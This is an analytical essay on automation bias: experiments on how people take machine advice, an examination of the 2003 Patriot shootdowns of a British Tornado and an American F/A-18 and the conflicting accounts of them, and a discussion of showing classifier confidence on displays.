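An experimenter can compare sources fairly by attributing identically worded advice to a person and to a machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) did this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features partly or wholly hidden.

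After answering, most participants saw a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The adviser was described as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or "still undergoing testing". The advice was right or wrong at random, so the advisers described as well tested were no more accurate than the others.

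People changed their answer after 23% of recommendations. About half of the recommendations must have agreed with the first answer, so people probably switched after closer to half of those that contradicted them. The source made little difference. People switched more often for the human when both advisers were well tested, and more often for the AI when both were still in testing. The description of testing raised switching by less than two percentage points for either adviser, about half the effect of making the pictures harder.

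Experience with AI had a larger and less regular effect. The chance of switching after AI advice was 20% among people with the least AI knowledge, familiarity and experience, rose to 25% among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Skill at the task also mattered. People who got every practice aircraft wrong switched after more than 25% of AI recommendations, while those who got them all right switched after 18%.

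The average participant, however, identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who can't do the task gives up almost nothing by taking advice from any source. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a reasonable stand-in for the junior personnel who do this work, but a trained operator can form their own judgment and would have to abandon it to accept conflicting advice.

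### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure how people handled AI advice, they used only the easier rounds, in which people could find the right answer by looking carefully at the picture.

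| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, out of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice when they received it, after statistical adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" right AI advice, out of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

One of the two measures of wrong acceptance gives lower figures because about half the rounds it includes had correct advice, which made a commission error impossible. On both measures, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did.

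The rejection figures probably greatly overstate how often respondents wrongly rejected advice. Kahn and colleagues, who interpret the figures as evidence that both groups resist good advice more than they accept bad advice, count advice as followed only if the respondent switched to match it. A cadet who had already identified the aircraft correctly, and then read advice that agreed, apparently counts as having rejected it. Taken literally, the counts would mean that cadets rejected almost nine in ten correct recommendations, if half the advice was right. The similarity between the two groups also doesn't show that they are equally averse to AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

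The researchers cautiously suggest that cadets accepted wrong advice less often because of their military education and exposure to AI. Cadets did know more about AI, but in the statistical model neither AI background nor practice score predicted who followed wrong advice, and the difference between the groups remained after adjusting for both. The cadets may have differed in some other way, such as how seriously they took an identification task, or the gap could partly reflect the three years between the surveys. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because people weren't randomly assigned to West Point.

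Cadets paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was. They switched 8.5% of the time for well-tested advisers and 4.6% for those still in testing, while the public's rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. Neither group responded significantly differently to human and AI advisers. Overall switching is about twice as high in the study's summary statistics, so the comparisons are more trustworthy than the percentages.

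The testing description also gives people a reason to expect better advice, so it isn't framing either. Cadets who relied on it reasoned sensibly from a false premise. A Patriot crew that heard in training how thoroughly the Army tested its classifier is in a similar position if the testing didn't cover the kind of aircraft now on the screen.

### Answering before the advice appears

In both aircraft experiments, everyone gave an answer before seeing any advice. That could be one reason the cadets followed so little of the wrong advice compared with Skitka's students, who saw each directive while they were still doing the task. But the two tasks differ in many other ways, and neither aircraft experiment included a group that saw the advice first, so neither can show what effect the order had.

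*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) has the same gap. It measured the pension portfolios that 400 people chose before and after AI advice. People who started further from the recommended portfolio also finished further from it, almost one for one. Neither a treatment using the AI model GPT-4o nor one adding a rationale detectably changed how closely people followed the advice. People seem to stick to their first answers, at least when they have money and their own preferences to consider, but it is unclear what these participants would have chosen if the advice had come first.

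Two earlier experiments did include the missing comparison. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs that force people to think before they accept AI advice, including one that asked people for their own answer before showing the AI's. The 199 participants relied less on wrong advice with these designs than when they were just shown the AI's suggestion and an explanation. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most.

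The following year, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional reading before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Recording the provisional reading did not lengthen the task, perhaps because the radiologists had to study the image anyway.

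If air-defense crews behaved like the radiologists, answering first would prevent some mistaken shots but let some attackers through. It would also take time. If an operator needs 7 to 10 seconds for a separate judgment, as the people in the aircraft experiments did, that uses between a fifth and a third of the warning time for a missile that arrives in 33 seconds. For forty tracks, even 7 seconds each comes to almost five minutes.

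The console also makes it hard to get an independent judgment, because the label is always on the map and the operator has usually seen it before anyone asks for a human answer. The console would have to hide the label until the operator had looked at the track's speed, height and course and committed to an answer. Hiding the labels on all tracks would make the map much less useful in a raid. It would be more workable to hide them only on tracks whose cues conflict, much as Chinnis's screening condition sent people to the most doubtful aircraft, and only while there was still time to wait for an answer.

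## Patriot's missile labels and the 2003 shootdowns

None of these experiments tested a trained crew at a real console during a war. The closest evidence comes from the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, when Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen, and an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery. Before each shootdown, the crew's screen showed the symbol for an enemy missile.

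The US Army classified its reports on the two losses, and much of the record is still secret. The public accounts are based on a British summary of the Tornado inquiry, a few American summaries, press reports and the work of John Hawley, an Army psychologist who read the investigators' documents.

### What the missile labels allowed a crew to do

Patriot's main task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, the batteries had no assigned role against aircraft but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles (ARMs). Crews therefore normally had no reason to fire at a track the computer labeled "aircraft", but the rules allowed a shot if the label changed to tactical ballistic missile (TBM) or ARM.

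The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* quotes Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, who asked soon afterwards why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all, since Iraq had none in the air. The crews believed they were shooting at missiles.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains in general terms that the computer recognized hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. None of the public accounts gives the speeds, heights or angles at which one label replaced another.

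The computer and the crew therefore both used IFF. A missing reply helped the computer classify a track as a missile. The crew then interrogated the track to see whether it was friendly, and again got no reply. An operator could easily take the second missing reply as confirmation of the label, although it was largely the same evidence.

Once a track was labeled a TBM, the battery could engage it if it threatened a defended place. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot batteries destroyed nine Iraqi missiles and held their fire against another six because of where they were predicted to land. Batteries generally engaged ballistic missiles in automatic mode. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that such an engagement is too complex and too short for an operator to control each step.

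An anti-radiation missile (ARM) label left the crew less to work out, because the missile would be aimed at the battery itself. The rules of engagement let the crew fire in self-defense, even when the battery was operating on its own. Because the rules and the crews' drills attached a response to each label, the labels worked much like commands.

### The loss of the Tornado

Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot missile hit it at 2:48 a.m. on March 23, which was still March 22 in Britain, so sources differ on the date. The aircraft had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet.

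The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when the symbol for an anti-radiation missile appeared, coming directly toward them. They interrogated the track and got no answer. The track now met all the criteria, and they fired. Their missile killed the aircraft's pilot, Kevin Main, and its navigator, David Williams.

The British board of inquiry traced the Tornado's anti-radiation missile (ARM) label to the computer's criteria, which were very broad because they covered the many ARMs in use around the world. A Tornado starting its descent met these criteria. The board thought they should have been much tighter and reflected the threat from Iraq. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reports that nobody fired an anti-radiation weapon at coalition ground forces during the war. If so, every ARM label that was supposed to mark an Iraqi attack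 was false.

McCarthy (2013) notes in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* that the crew could have narrowed the criteria themselves by typing in settings for the Iraqi threat through the console's tabular displays. Battalion headquarters would normally have supplied such information over a data link, but the battery had no link, and headquarters didn't pass on the instruction by voice either.

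The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a radio relay at a neighboring battery. The missing link also left them without a wider picture of the airspace, which the board thought would probably have helped them recognize the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

The IFF was broken. A reply in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, would have prevented both the ARM classification and the engagement. Ground staff had checked Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches during the flight, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft replied to any interrogation on the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning.

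The battery also hadn't loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The board counted this as a contributory factor, and McCarthy calls Mode 1 a double-check. But the codes could have helped only if the Tornado's equipment could still answer in Mode 1, which seems doubtful if the equipment had lost power.

The board found that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The AI Incident Database quotes a reporter with another unit who saw Patriot computers label American aircraft as ballistic missiles, and adds that the system only sometimes corrected the error.

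According to the board, the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and didn't focus on threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms. Waiting would also have been frightening for the crew that shot down the Tornado, because if the label had been right, the missile would have been heading for the radar a short distance from where they sat.

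*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF and found that the crew had followed the procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but it counted the rules themselves among the causes because they weren't robust enough to protect a mislabeled friendly aircraft.

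### The F-16 that fired on a battery

In late March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The Los Angeles Times gives the date as March 24 and the place as about 30 miles south of Najaf, while *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004) gives the date as March 25. The pilot fired a radar-seeking missile, which disabled the battery but injured no one. A reporter who was there, quoted in the AI Incident Database, recalls that everyone thought they were under Iraqi mortar attack.

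The Defense Science Board attributes the F-16's attack to a belief that the Patriot battery was an enemy missile system. The pilot therefore made the mistaken identification, so the incident reveals little about Patriot's console. It's unclear how Patriot's computer had classified the F-16. The incident does show that anti-radiation missiles were a real danger, even if this one came from the battery's own side.

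### The loss of the F/A-18

Hawley reports that after the Tornado loss, batteries kept their computers in automatic mode but put their launchers in standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready." Commanders apparently wanted this pause to allow a second look at each track. The arrangement depended on everyone remembering that returning a launcher to "ready" would release any engagement the computer had already prepared.

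On April 2, two F/A-18s were returning past Karbala to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account of what happened next. A Patriot battery mistook the F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's coordination center, which designated the flight path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and decided it was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

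*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) gives the fullest public description of what the screens showed. Riggs, a television reporter, had traveled with the second battery, Echo, but left before the shootdown and relied on unnamed sources for it. According to them, Echo's console showed a ballistic missile symbol, a launch point in Iraq, and an impact point on Echo's own position, and indicated that several batteries were tracking the missile. The coordination center's screen showed the same missile and another track, which the radar had identified as unknown.

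The tactical director at the coordination center then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the director either didn't know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired, killing White. Riggs reports that Echo's screens then showed the ballistic missile as destroyed, and that the crew were euphoric.

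About 100 miles farther south, the crew of Alpha Battery faced almost the same choice. Their screen had shown the other F/A-18 as an unknown, then suddenly labeled it a ballistic missile. They had orders to launch, according to Riggs's sources, but they also had more time because they were farther back. The officers waited to examine the flight data and didn't fire.

An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, saying there was enough evidence to stop the engagement after the launch. Hawley considers this hindsight bias. Central Command decided against any punishment.

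### Where the accounts conflict

The shootdowns have become standard examples of people deferring to machines, and writers often repeat the details as if they were settled. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) blames displays that were "confusing and often incorrect" and reports that operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's program for fitting equipment to its users, also reports a much shorter time than the British summary does.

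| Point in dispute | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide about the Tornado | About one minute (Ministry of Defence) | Less than 10 seconds (Hawley in 2007); ten seconds to veto, in a passage covering both shootdowns (Cummings) |
| Who launched at the Tornado | The crew (Ministry of Defence) | Probably the computer, in automatic mode (Bertuccelli) |
| Who launched at the F/A-18 | The coordination center ordered two missiles launched (The Washington Post, on Central Command's summary) | The computer, once the launchers were ready (Hawley in 2017; Riggs) |
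| What the crews saw on April 2 | The F/A-18, with the wrong label (Hawley in 2007; The Washington Post) | A false track, after which the interceptor found the F/A-18 (Hawley in 2017) |

The times may describe different intervals. One minute could be the time from when the symbol appears to the expected impact, and ten seconds the part in which an operator could still stop the computer. Bertuccelli's timeline for engaging a missile allows about 20 seconds for detection, 10 to 60 seconds for the crew to verify the launch, impact point and identification, and another 20 seconds to select a launcher. A single engagement could therefore include both a one-minute and a ten-second window.

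None of the figures is very reliable. The Times reports that the Tornado was about 16 miles, or one minute's flying time, from the battery. That implies a speed of 960 miles an hour, which is well above the speed of sound and unlikely for an aircraft coming in to land, so the minute may be the time a missile would have needed. Cummings cites an Army briefing from 2003, but the same passage misdates the war to 2004 and counts the Tornado's navigator as a pilot. Hawley doesn't explain the figure of less than 10 seconds. The British figure is the best of the three because it comes from an inquiry that had witness statements from both countries. The difference matters because an operator can hook a track and read its speed in a minute but may not be able to in ten seconds.

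The dispute over who launched at the Tornado may be partly about wording. If a crew in automatic mode lets the computer proceed, one could still say the crew launched the missile, and "deciding whether to engage" would mean deciding whether to intervene. Bertuccelli states in the slides only that people believed the shootdowns happened in this mode. Hawley writes that the later standby rule let batteries *remain* in automatic, which suggests but doesn't establish that the Tornado was shot down in that mode.

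The F/A-18 accounts are easier to reconcile. Hawley calls the order to bring the launchers to ready "tantamount to an order to engage", so Central Command may have recorded it as an order to engage. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that the inquiry found violations of standard launch procedures, but Central Command's summary gave no more detail. Riggs's sources support the account of an automatic launch, but they aren't always reliable. Riggs reports in one place that the Tornado appeared as a cruise missile, and elsewhere in the same story that both lost aircraft appeared as ballistic missiles, while the British inquiry found that the Tornado's symbol was for an ARM.

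The remaining conflict matters most for judging the display. In 2007, Hawley wrote that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In 2017, Hawley wrote that there was no missile and that electromagnetic interference with the radar had created a false track. When the PAC-3 interceptor approached the place where the missile should have been, its seeker searched for a target and found the F/A-18.

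Postol's *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* suggests how such a track could arise. A radar measures distance by timing the echo of its pulse. If two similar Patriot radars track one aircraft, the first may pick up an echo of the second one's pulse. If that echo arrives a ten-thousandth of a second after the first radar's own, the radar adds 30 kilometers to the calculated round trip and places a "ghost" about 15 kilometers beyond the aircraft. At certain heights and distances, the ghost's apparent altitude, speed and rate of descent closely match those of a ballistic missile.

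The title describes this as a guess, and Postol had to estimate where the batteries were. MIT Technology Review adds a further step to the hypothesis, in which the computer correlates the ghost with a real aircraft nearby. If that happened on April 2, the explanations "misclassified aircraft" and "false track" would both be partly right.

### What the console showed about certainty

Public descriptions of Patriot's screen are brief but consistent. According to Bertuccelli, the symbols are green for friendly, amber for unknown and red for hostile. According to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other*, a track that matched the profile of an enemy aircraft or missile appeared as hostile. An operator could call up the track's flight history, or press a tab named "track amplification data" to see whether it was flying at the speed of a missile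 or of an aircraft.

It is reasonable to infer that Patriot's console did not show how confident the computer was in its classification. The public accounts contain no mention of a percentage, a word such as "probable", or shading that would distinguish a track that barely met the criteria from one that met them easily, though they also contain no statement that such cues were absent. Riggs watched soldiers struggle for weeks to tell false missile tracks from real ones, and a confidence figure would have been an obvious thing to look at. But the detailed investigations are secret, and a short summary could easily leave out a minor indicator.

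Riggs's sources called the F/A-18's symbol "highly credible" and unlike any false track the crew had seen. They may have been describing the symbol itself or only their reaction to what surrounded it.

Echo's crew had one sign of how likely the label was to be right, because several batteries were tracking the missile. This would have been good evidence if the batteries' errors were independent. But the batteries used the same kind of radar and software, and in Postol's hypothesis neighboring radars create the ghosts between them. Under those conditions, a second detection adds much less evidence than it seems to. Seeing several batteries track the missile made the crews more confident when a warning would have helped.

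A more prominent speed reading might have saved White if the radar was tracking his F/A-18, because Riggs puts the speed of Iraqi missiles at up to three times that of sound, and the reading would have exposed the mistake. If the radar was tracking a ghost, the reading would have supported the label, since the system classifies a ghost as a missile when it has a missile's speed and descent. Alpha's crew decided not to fire after looking at the data, which suggests that the numbers on their screen didn't fit a missile. But they were using a different radar to follow the other aircraft, so their decision doesn't establish what Echo's crew would have seen.

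A speed reading might not have raised doubts about the Tornado's classification, because the criteria were so broad that an aircraft's descent met them. The track's history might have been more useful. An anti-radiation missile starts its flight when an aircraft releases it, so a track that had stayed level for several minutes before descending would have been hard to explain as a missile. The British summary doesn't state how long the battery had been tracking the Tornado.

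These differences affect whether the shootdowns count as commission errors, which require that evidence against the advice was available. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made the obvious check, IFF, and the result agreed with the label. The F/A-18 shootdown fits the definition better if the operators could have seen the aircraft's true speed by pressing one button, though even then the computer may have fired before anyone knowingly accepted its advice.

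### How much of the blame belongs to the display

Cummings's phrase "confusing and often incorrect" covers two faults that need different fixes. When a symbol is incorrect, the classifier has made the error, and even a perfectly clear screen would have shown the wrong symbol. The display is at fault only for making the error hard to notice.

The British board did not name the display as a cause. It listed eight contributory factors:

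- the ARM classification criteria
- the rules of engagement for ARMs
- firing doctrine and crew training
- the battery's isolation
- the battery's IFF procedures
- the Tornado's faulty IFF
- aircraft routing and airspace control
- orders and instructions

This does not show that the display played no part, because the board also discounted other factors that the summary does not name, and the board may never have examined the display closely.

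IFF failure is best supported as a cause in the Tornado shootdown, where the board of inquiry found that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises. But no public account reports a fault in White's IFF, and if the battery was tracking a ghost track, a working transponder might not have affected it.

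Poor communications explain much more about the Tornado shootdown than about the F/A-18 shootdown. The battery that fired on the Tornado was nearly isolated, and McCarthy doubts that its crew could have checked with headquarters in time over the voice relay. On April 2, when the F/A-18 was shot down, the batteries could talk to the coordination center, but the connection spread the mistake and made it more convincing. A shared picture corrects errors only if some of the people or sensors contributing to it have better information.

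Radar interference is a plausible cause of the F/A-18's label, but the British account of the Tornado shows no sign of it. The flight profile, broad criteria and missing reply are enough to explain the Tornado's classification. The rules of engagement mattered in both cases because they permitted crews to fire on the basis of a wrong label. Stricter rules would have made it harder to defend against ballistic missiles, since, as Hawley points out, there is often too little time to ask a higher authority before engaging one.

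Writers on automation most often attribute the shootdowns to excessive trust. The Army's inquiry, in passages that Hawley quotes, criticized "rote drills" and called Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard." Operational tests had already shown that the system misclassified tracks, but training and procedures didn't take this into account. Riggs describes a similar complaint in an internal Army report, that a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion and nobody told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

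Blind trust explains the actions of Echo's crew less well. Their battalion had been seeing false missiles for weeks, and its commander had angrily demanded an explanation from the manufacturer's representative. Soldiers once nearly fired on a Navy F-18 that appeared as a ballistic missile, until an employee of the manufacturer ran in shouting at them not to shoot. These soldiers knew the label could be wrong, but they had no quick way to tell when it was.

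Hawley traces the shootdowns to decisions made years before the 2003 war. Designers automated tasks without working out what operators would still have to do or whether they could do it. Testers found classification errors, and developers pursued technical fixes, but the crews did not learn of the errors. After Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army came to trust the system without question. It drilled crews in routines and put inexperienced people in key positions, and in 2003 the crews acted as they had been trained.

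This account covers training and organization well, but it wasn't meant to measure how much the display contributed to the shootdowns. Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned the study, asked how the Army had reached a point where such incidents were almost inevitable, and already suspected an "absolute trust in automation." Hawley had also been warning about Patriot's automatic mode since 1992, and so had reached the conclusion before the evidence from Iraq existed. However, those early warnings make the explanation more credible than one devised afterwards.

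Vane also complained of operators' "lack of cognizance" of what was on their displays, which suggests that the screens held useful information that crews didn't take in. Hawley, reviewing two decades of testing, identified a related failure. Early evaluators of Patriot relied heavily on questionnaires and studied the display's symbols, controls and other features, but they missed the larger shift in the operator's job to supervisory control.

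The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's "operating philosophy, protocols, displays, and software" were poorly suited to the war, and it also cited failures of IFF and shared awareness. The system ran largely automatically, and its operators had learned to trust the software, as they would need to in a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while the coalition flew some 41,000 flights, more than 4,000 for each missile engaged. With so many friendly flights, even a very rare labeling error was likely to endanger a friendly aircraft eventually.

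The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, and expected this to require changes to the software, displays and training together. It didn't estimate how much each had contributed to the shootdowns, and it warned that the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes. Riggs reports that none of the electronic data recorders in Echo's battalion were working.

Two comparisons from Riggs's account come closest to isolating the effect of the display, though both depend on unnamed sources. Alpha and Echo were in the same battalion and presumably had the same type of console. Both saw an F/A-18 reclassified as a ballistic missile, but Alpha had more time and held its fire. The day after White's death, Echo's console showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once while the battery was out of contact with the coordination center. The crew had authority to shoot but no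 longer trusted the system enough to do so.

The display was presumably the same each time, so time and trust must account for much of the difference. Fifteen missiles at once are also less believable than one, and a crew that had just helped to kill an American pilot had good reason to hesitate. But a different display might still have helped. Alpha's officers used their extra time to find the flight data. If the speed had been next to the symbol, Echo's crew could have read it without opening another panel, provided their radar was tracking an aircraft and not a ghost.

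## Showing how confident the machine is in its classification

Public accounts of the 2003 shootdowns give no sign that Patriot crews could see how close a track had come to getting a different label. A confidence cue, such as a percentage, a word like "probable", a faded symbol or a graph of recent readings, would give them some idea. Researchers have tested such cues since the 1980s, and much of the apparent disagreement among their results comes from differences in how much useful information the cues gave.

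### From a score to a label

A classifier usually starts by combining measurements such as speed, height and angle of descent into a score that rises as the track looks more like a missile. The designer picks a threshold, and the classifier labels tracks that score above it "missile" and those below it "aircraft".

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.6. A track at 0.99 and a track at 0.61 both appear on the map as missiles, with the same symbol and color. A track at 0.59 appears as an aircraft, although its score is almost identical to that of the track at 0.61. A slight change in the measurements can also move a track's score across the threshold, and the operator then sees the symbol change abruptly, as if something important had happened.

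A lower threshold catches more missiles and mislabels more aircraft. The right place for it depends on how bad each error is. Let p be the true probability that a track is a missile, and suppose that shooting down a friendly aircraft is k times as bad as letting a missile through. Holding fire then has an expected cost of p, and firing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × k. Firing is the better choice when

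p > k / (k + 1)

If firing wrongly is 10 times as bad as failing to fire at a real threat (k = 10), the crew should fire only when the probability of a threat is above about 91%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If the missile may carry nerve gas into a city and k is only 0.1, the threshold drops to about 9%. A designer who builds in one threshold has in effect chosen one value of k for every battery in every situation, and the operator can't tell from the label what that value is.

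Some identification software works with probabilities. Butler, Baker and colleagues describe a prototype for the US Office of Naval Research that combines evidence from several sources by Bayes' rule and revises its estimates of an aircraft's allegiance, nationality, type and intent as more evidence arrives. It's less clear that Patriot had a probability to show. The British inquiry into the Tornado described criteria that a track meets or fails to meet, and a system built that way might be able to show only the margin by which a track met them.

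### Reliability, confidence and calibration

The percentage beside a symbol on the map is the machine's confidence in its classification of that particular track, and it may be 99% for one track and 60% for the next. This differs from the "95% accurate" in a sales brochure, which is the classifier's overall reliability, the share of all its labels that it gets right. An operator can learn the overall figure in training, but it is the same for every track.

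The computer's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often its classifications are correct over many cases. For example, about 70% of the tracks it marks as 70% likely to be missiles should turn out to be missiles.

A calibrated figure can still be useless. If one track in 4,000 is a missile, a computer could mark every track "0.025% missile" and be perfectly calibrated without helping the crew find the missile. Another classifier may rank tracks correctly but overstate its confidence, so that its "99%" labels are right 80% of the time and its "90%" labels are right half the time. A crew could use those figures to decide which track to check first, but would fire too readily if it took them literally.

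### What a missile label was worth in 2003

The coalition flew more than 4,000 flights in Iraq for every ballistic missile that Patriot engaged. Patriot's real error rates aren't public, so the ones here are hypothetical. Suppose there are 4,000 friendly flights and one missile, and that the classifier recognizes 99% of missiles. If it mislabels one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it produces 0.4 false missile labels on average for every 0.99 correct ones. The probability that a missile label is right is then

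0.99 / (0.99 + 0.4) ≈ 0.71

If it mislabels one flight in 1,000, there are four false labels for every 0.99 correct ones, and the probability falls to about 20%. Other ratios give very different results:

| Friendly flights per missile | Missile label is right, if 1 flight in 10,000 gets a false label | Missile label is right, if 1 flight in 1,000 gets a false label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a test with equal numbers) | 99.99% | 99.9% |
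| 20 (just after a reported launch, say) | 99.8% | 98% |
| 4,000 (roughly the 2003 ratio) | 71% | 20% |

If engineers took the confidence figure from a test with equal numbers of missiles and aircraft, the console could show "99.9%" beside labels that were wrong four times out of five, which would be worse than showing no figure. To avoid this, the computer would have to account for how many friendly aircraft are flying and whether anyone has reported a launch, but an isolated battery may have neither piece of information.

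The 2003 ratio is rough. Many of the flights never came near a Patriot radar, so 4,000 is too high for a typical battery, but a single flight could also pass several batteries, each of which could mislabel it. The risk also varies between flights. An aircraft with a dead transponder descending toward a battery is much more likely to be mislabeled than one cruising past with a working transponder.

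### Confidence that changes from case to case

Wrong commands did a lot of harm in Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment, so the same task was a good one for testing a remedy. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that used a neural network to detect icing. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half also saw a continuously updated display of the aid's current confidence.

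Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working. This last benefit may not apply to air defense, since a crew has little chance to undo a launch.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports an experiment in which students who saw how confident an automated aid was did no better overall than those who didn't, and were no faster. Each of the 131 students carried out 200 missions, choosing which of two uncrewed vehicles to send. The aid recommended one and was right 75% of the time. For about half the students, it also showed whether it was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers had explained that these words meant a 90% or 60% chance of being right, and those figures were accurate.

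The students did use the cue. When the aid was only "somewhat" confident, they rejected more of its wrong advice, but they also rejected more of its right advice, took longer and found the work harder. The opposite happened in high-confidence missions, which were equally common, so the effects roughly cancelled out.

The confidence levels in the two experiments had very different meanings:

| Experiment | Aid is right when confidence is high | Aid is right when confidence is low |
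|---|---|---|
| Icing | 89% | 25% |
| Uncrewed vehicles | 90% | 60% |

In a simplified task with two possible answers, an aid reports high and low confidence equally often, and the person using it can't check anything. With the icing aid's figures, a person who follows all the advice is right 57% of the time. Following it only when confidence is high, and doing the opposite when it is low, raises that to 82%. With the other aid's figures, the best plan is to follow all the advice, which is right 75% of the time, so the confidence cue doesn't change what the person should do. People who can check the advice can use the 60% figure, because it shows them where checking is most likely to help. The students either didn't check hard enough or couldn't.

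A confidence cue helps most when it changes whether the crew should fire. If a mistaken shot is ten times as bad as failing to fire at a real missile, the crew should fire when the machine is 97% or 93% confident that a track is a missile, and hold fire at 60% or 20%. The crew gains a lot from being able to tell 97% from 60%, but little from telling 97% from 93% or 60% from 20%.

Some pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's study adopted the crude rule of rejecting all low-confidence advice, even though such advice was right about one time in four. The same rule could be terrible for a battery defending a city, because it could mean ignoring a real missile in one of every four low-confidence warnings.

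### Numbers, words and fading symbols

Infantry soldiers face a similar problem with identification aids on their rifles. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarizes Canadian military research on these devices. The aid sends a laser query to a target, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. Without a reply, the target is "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder is broken.

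The weight a soldier should give to "unknown" depends on how often unknown targets are enemies. If four in five are, the odds are 4 to 1 that the target is an enemy before the soldier considers anything else. If shooting a friend is as bad as failing to shoot an enemy, the soldier should fire unless what they see favors a friend by more than 4 to 1. If shooting a friend is ten times as bad, the soldier needs odds of 10 to 1, so what they see must favor an enemy by at least 2.5 to 1. Researchers can compare how cautious people are with how cautious they should be by this calculation, and treat the difference as a sign that they rely on the aid too much or too little.

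Wang, Jamieson and Hollands used this method in 2009 with 24 people in a simulated combat task. They varied the aid's reliability and disclosed it to half the participants, who then adjusted their caution more appropriately than the others. Bryant adds that participants had trouble estimating the reliability themselves. These findings support stating overall reliability, at least where crews have no good way to learn it.

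In a study published in 2011, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson tested ways of displaying the reliability of an identification aid. One design was a graphic that broke up and dimmed as reliability fell, and another showed reliability as a proportion. They also compared putting this information in the identification signal with putting it beside the signal. People distinguished enemies from friends better with the degrading graphic, and they relied on the aid more appropriately when the identification signal included the reliability information.

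In 2002, Richard Finger and Ann Bisantz tested degraded symbols for simulated radar contacts. In their first experiment, people could sort and rank blurred or blended icons by how uncertain they looked, without any numbers. In the second, people who saw only degraded icons judged whether contacts were friendly or hostile as well as those who also saw numerical probabilities, and did better on some measures. Putting a number on every symbol may therefore clutter the display without giving a hurried operator much useful information.

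The rifle-aid result also suggests building a confidence cue into the label on the map, because in a side panel it would be as easy to miss as the speed shown there.

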